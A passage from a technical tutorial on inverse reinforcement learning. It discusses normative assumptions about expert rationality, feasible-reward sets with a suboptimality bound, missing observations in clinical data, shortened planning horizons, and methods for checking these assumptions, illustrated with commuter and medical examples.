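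Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people often agree about each other's motives because they share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody could learn these beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, from observed behaviour alone. IRL needs at least one, and "the expert is optimal" is a very strong one. The choice of assumption may not matter for prediction alone. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, notes that data can never change the relative probability of two theories with identical predictions, so either will do for prediction. But the choice matters for an assistant that acts on the commuter's behalf, because it has to choose between faster and slower routes.

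### Adding the missing information

One approach is to learn the expert's errors from tasks where the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis servers, whose reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The researchers fixed this reward and restricted the form of the servers' beliefs, which let them infer how the servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

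The same approach could measure the commuters' noise level. Suppose they choose between two options whose rewards we know to differ by 1, and they pick the better one 62% of the time. Their noise level is then about 2, so their weight on delay is −0.554. This assumes that their choices are as noisy in the test as in their commute.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) is part of the research on learning the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one such method, which starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a systematically irrational agent. The method relies either on examples that teach the planner directly or on the assumption that people are close to noisily rational.

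People's stated preferences are another source of evidence. If the commuters who avoid the toll said they would rather drive 20 minutes than 25 on a free road, the analyst could reject the weight of +0.277. But such answers have biases too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

### Accepting a set of rewards

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not assume a model of the expert's errors. The user sets a limit ε on how far each demonstrator may fall short of optimal. A reward r is feasible if

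(value of the best policy under r) − (demonstrator's value under r) ≤ ε

for every demonstrator. Suppose a driver's reward is minus the minutes, minus *a* for each dollar of toll, and poor choices cost at most the equivalent of 2 minutes per trip. One driver takes a free 14-minute road instead of a 10-minute road with a $3 toll. This gives 14 − (10 + 3*a*) ≤ 2, so *a* is at least 2/3. Another pays $4 for a 12-minute road when a free one takes 20 minutes, so *a* is at most 2.5. If both drivers were exactly optimal, *a* would be between 4/3 and 2.

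Each new demonstrator can shrink the set of feasible rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that this set closely matches the one an optimal expert would give if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the limits are tight. The match can also be close when every demonstrator is poor, as long as their different strengths together rule out the wrong rewards.

They tested the second case on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The score measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, so lower was better. Going from 1 to 20 demonstrators reduced the new method's score from 0.389 to 0.043, while a maximum entropy baseline's score fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a separate test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. The final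 scores were 0.002 for the new method and 0.330 for the baseline.

A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Each of five programmed demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly and made errors with the other four. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy baseline. A constant score would get 50%. The baseline fell below 50% because it gives high rewards to frequent actions, and most of the demonstrators' actions were wrong.

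The limit ε is still a normative assumption. For example, it excludes a commuter who always picks the worst route, because that commuter would fall too far short of optimal. A limit that is too small can also exclude the true reward, and one that is too large leaves the set of rewards too wide to be useful. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose limit when the right one is unknown, then tightening it while checking performance on validation data. The set also contains useless rewards, such as a constant, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be worse. They can narrow the set further with information on how much better one demonstrator is than another.

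### When the record is incomplete

Good decisions can look like mistakes if the data omit something the expert saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were wrong. The data are equally consistent with every decision being right. Choosing between these explanations depends on whether the analyst trusts the records or the doctors more.

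Benac and colleagues trust the doctors and estimate how much information must be missing. They first fit an ordinary reward and freeze it, then look for the smallest correction to the reward in each episode that makes the recorded actions look nearly optimal. A larger correction suggests that more relevant information is missing, but it doesn't show what that information was.

In simulated navigation tasks, the expert knew which way to turn at certain places, but the data recorded only the expert's position. Ordinary IRL predicted only 59% to 68% of actions at those places, but almost every action elsewhere. The average correction was 1.2 when the data omitted one left-or-right instruction and 2.7 when they omitted two independent ones. When one hidden instruction controlled both turns, the correction was 1.1, so the correction reflected the amount of missing information rather than the number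 of turns.

The team also used real intensive care records of treatment for low blood pressure:

| Information given to the algorithm | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Average correction |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 13.56 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 5.63 |

The corrections raised the match to about 90% in every row, but this is weak evidence for them because they were fitted to the same actions used to measure the match. The sizes of the corrections are more informative. Adding weak measurements hardly changed the correction, while adding all the measurements more than halved it. The remaining 5.63 could reflect what clinicians saw at the bedside, or real errors and disagreements. The method cannot distinguish between these because it assumes that the clinicians were nearly optimal.

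### Planning less far ahead than the expert

A deliberately wrong discount factor can improve imitation. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on four kinds of grid task, with 10 random environments for each. For different amounts of data, they fitted rewards using a range of discount factors below the experts' 0.99, then counted the states in which the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert's. The best discount factor was below 0.99 on every task, both for a version of Ng and Russell's linear programme and for maximum entropy IRL.

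They attribute this to overfitting. A learner that looks further ahead can explain a few demonstrations with rewards in many distant places, most of which may be wrong. Looking less far ahead leaves fewer such explanations, but the learner may miss consequences that mattered to the expert. This argument requires a restricted reward class, because if every action in every state can have its own reward, some reward function makes any given policy optimal even at a discount factor of zero.

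Their theoretical bound has one term for each side of this trade-off, but it is too loose to use for choosing a discount factor. If the true discount factor is 0.99 and the assumed one is 0.9, the term for short-sightedness alone is 90% of the largest possible total reward. They used cross-validation instead, fitting rewards to 80% of the demonstrations with 20 different discount factors and keeping the one that best predicted the other 20%. The resulting policies were almost as good as those from a discount factor chosen with access to the expert's action in every state.

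This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result because the two teams measure different things. Xu and colleagues count how many of their policy's actions match the expert's in the original environment, and they compute that policy with the same shortened horizon they used to fit the reward. The discount factor that produces the most matches may not be the expert's, so the reward inferred with it does not reliably describe what the expert wants.

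### Checking the assumption

An average over all held-out decisions can hide a systematic error, so it is better to group predictions by situation. In the navigation tasks above, ordinary IRL looked nearly perfect except at the few places where the hidden instructions mattered. For commuters, the groups might be free roads and toll roads, or familiar and unfamiliar trips. Errors that mostly go in one direction within a group suggest a missing feature, a false belief or a bias, while errors without a pattern are more consistent with noise.

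The analyst should also refit the reward under other plausible assumptions, for example by halving and doubling the noise level, trying several discount factors, and switching between the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. The analyst should compare the resulting decisions and forecasts rather than the weights, because the size of the weights changes with the noise level. In the car example, the forecast ranged from 48% to 99%, so the servicing records are not enough to determine it. The analyst would need separate evidence of how the household values the future, such as its choices between payments at different dates.

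Prediction tests cannot separate explanations that predict the same behaviour, so someone should also review what the expert knew. The reviewer can ask the expert, or someone who does the same job, about the decisions that have the lowest probability under the model. They can explain what they saw, which options they had, what they expected, and whether they would make the same choice again. Any missing fact that influenced the decision should be added as a feature, and any option the expert did not have should be removed from the model. A false belief should be represented in the dynamics that the model attributes to the expert, not in the reward. The reviewer should also look for recorded information that came too late to influence the expert, such as a traffic jam that formed after the driver had chosen a route.
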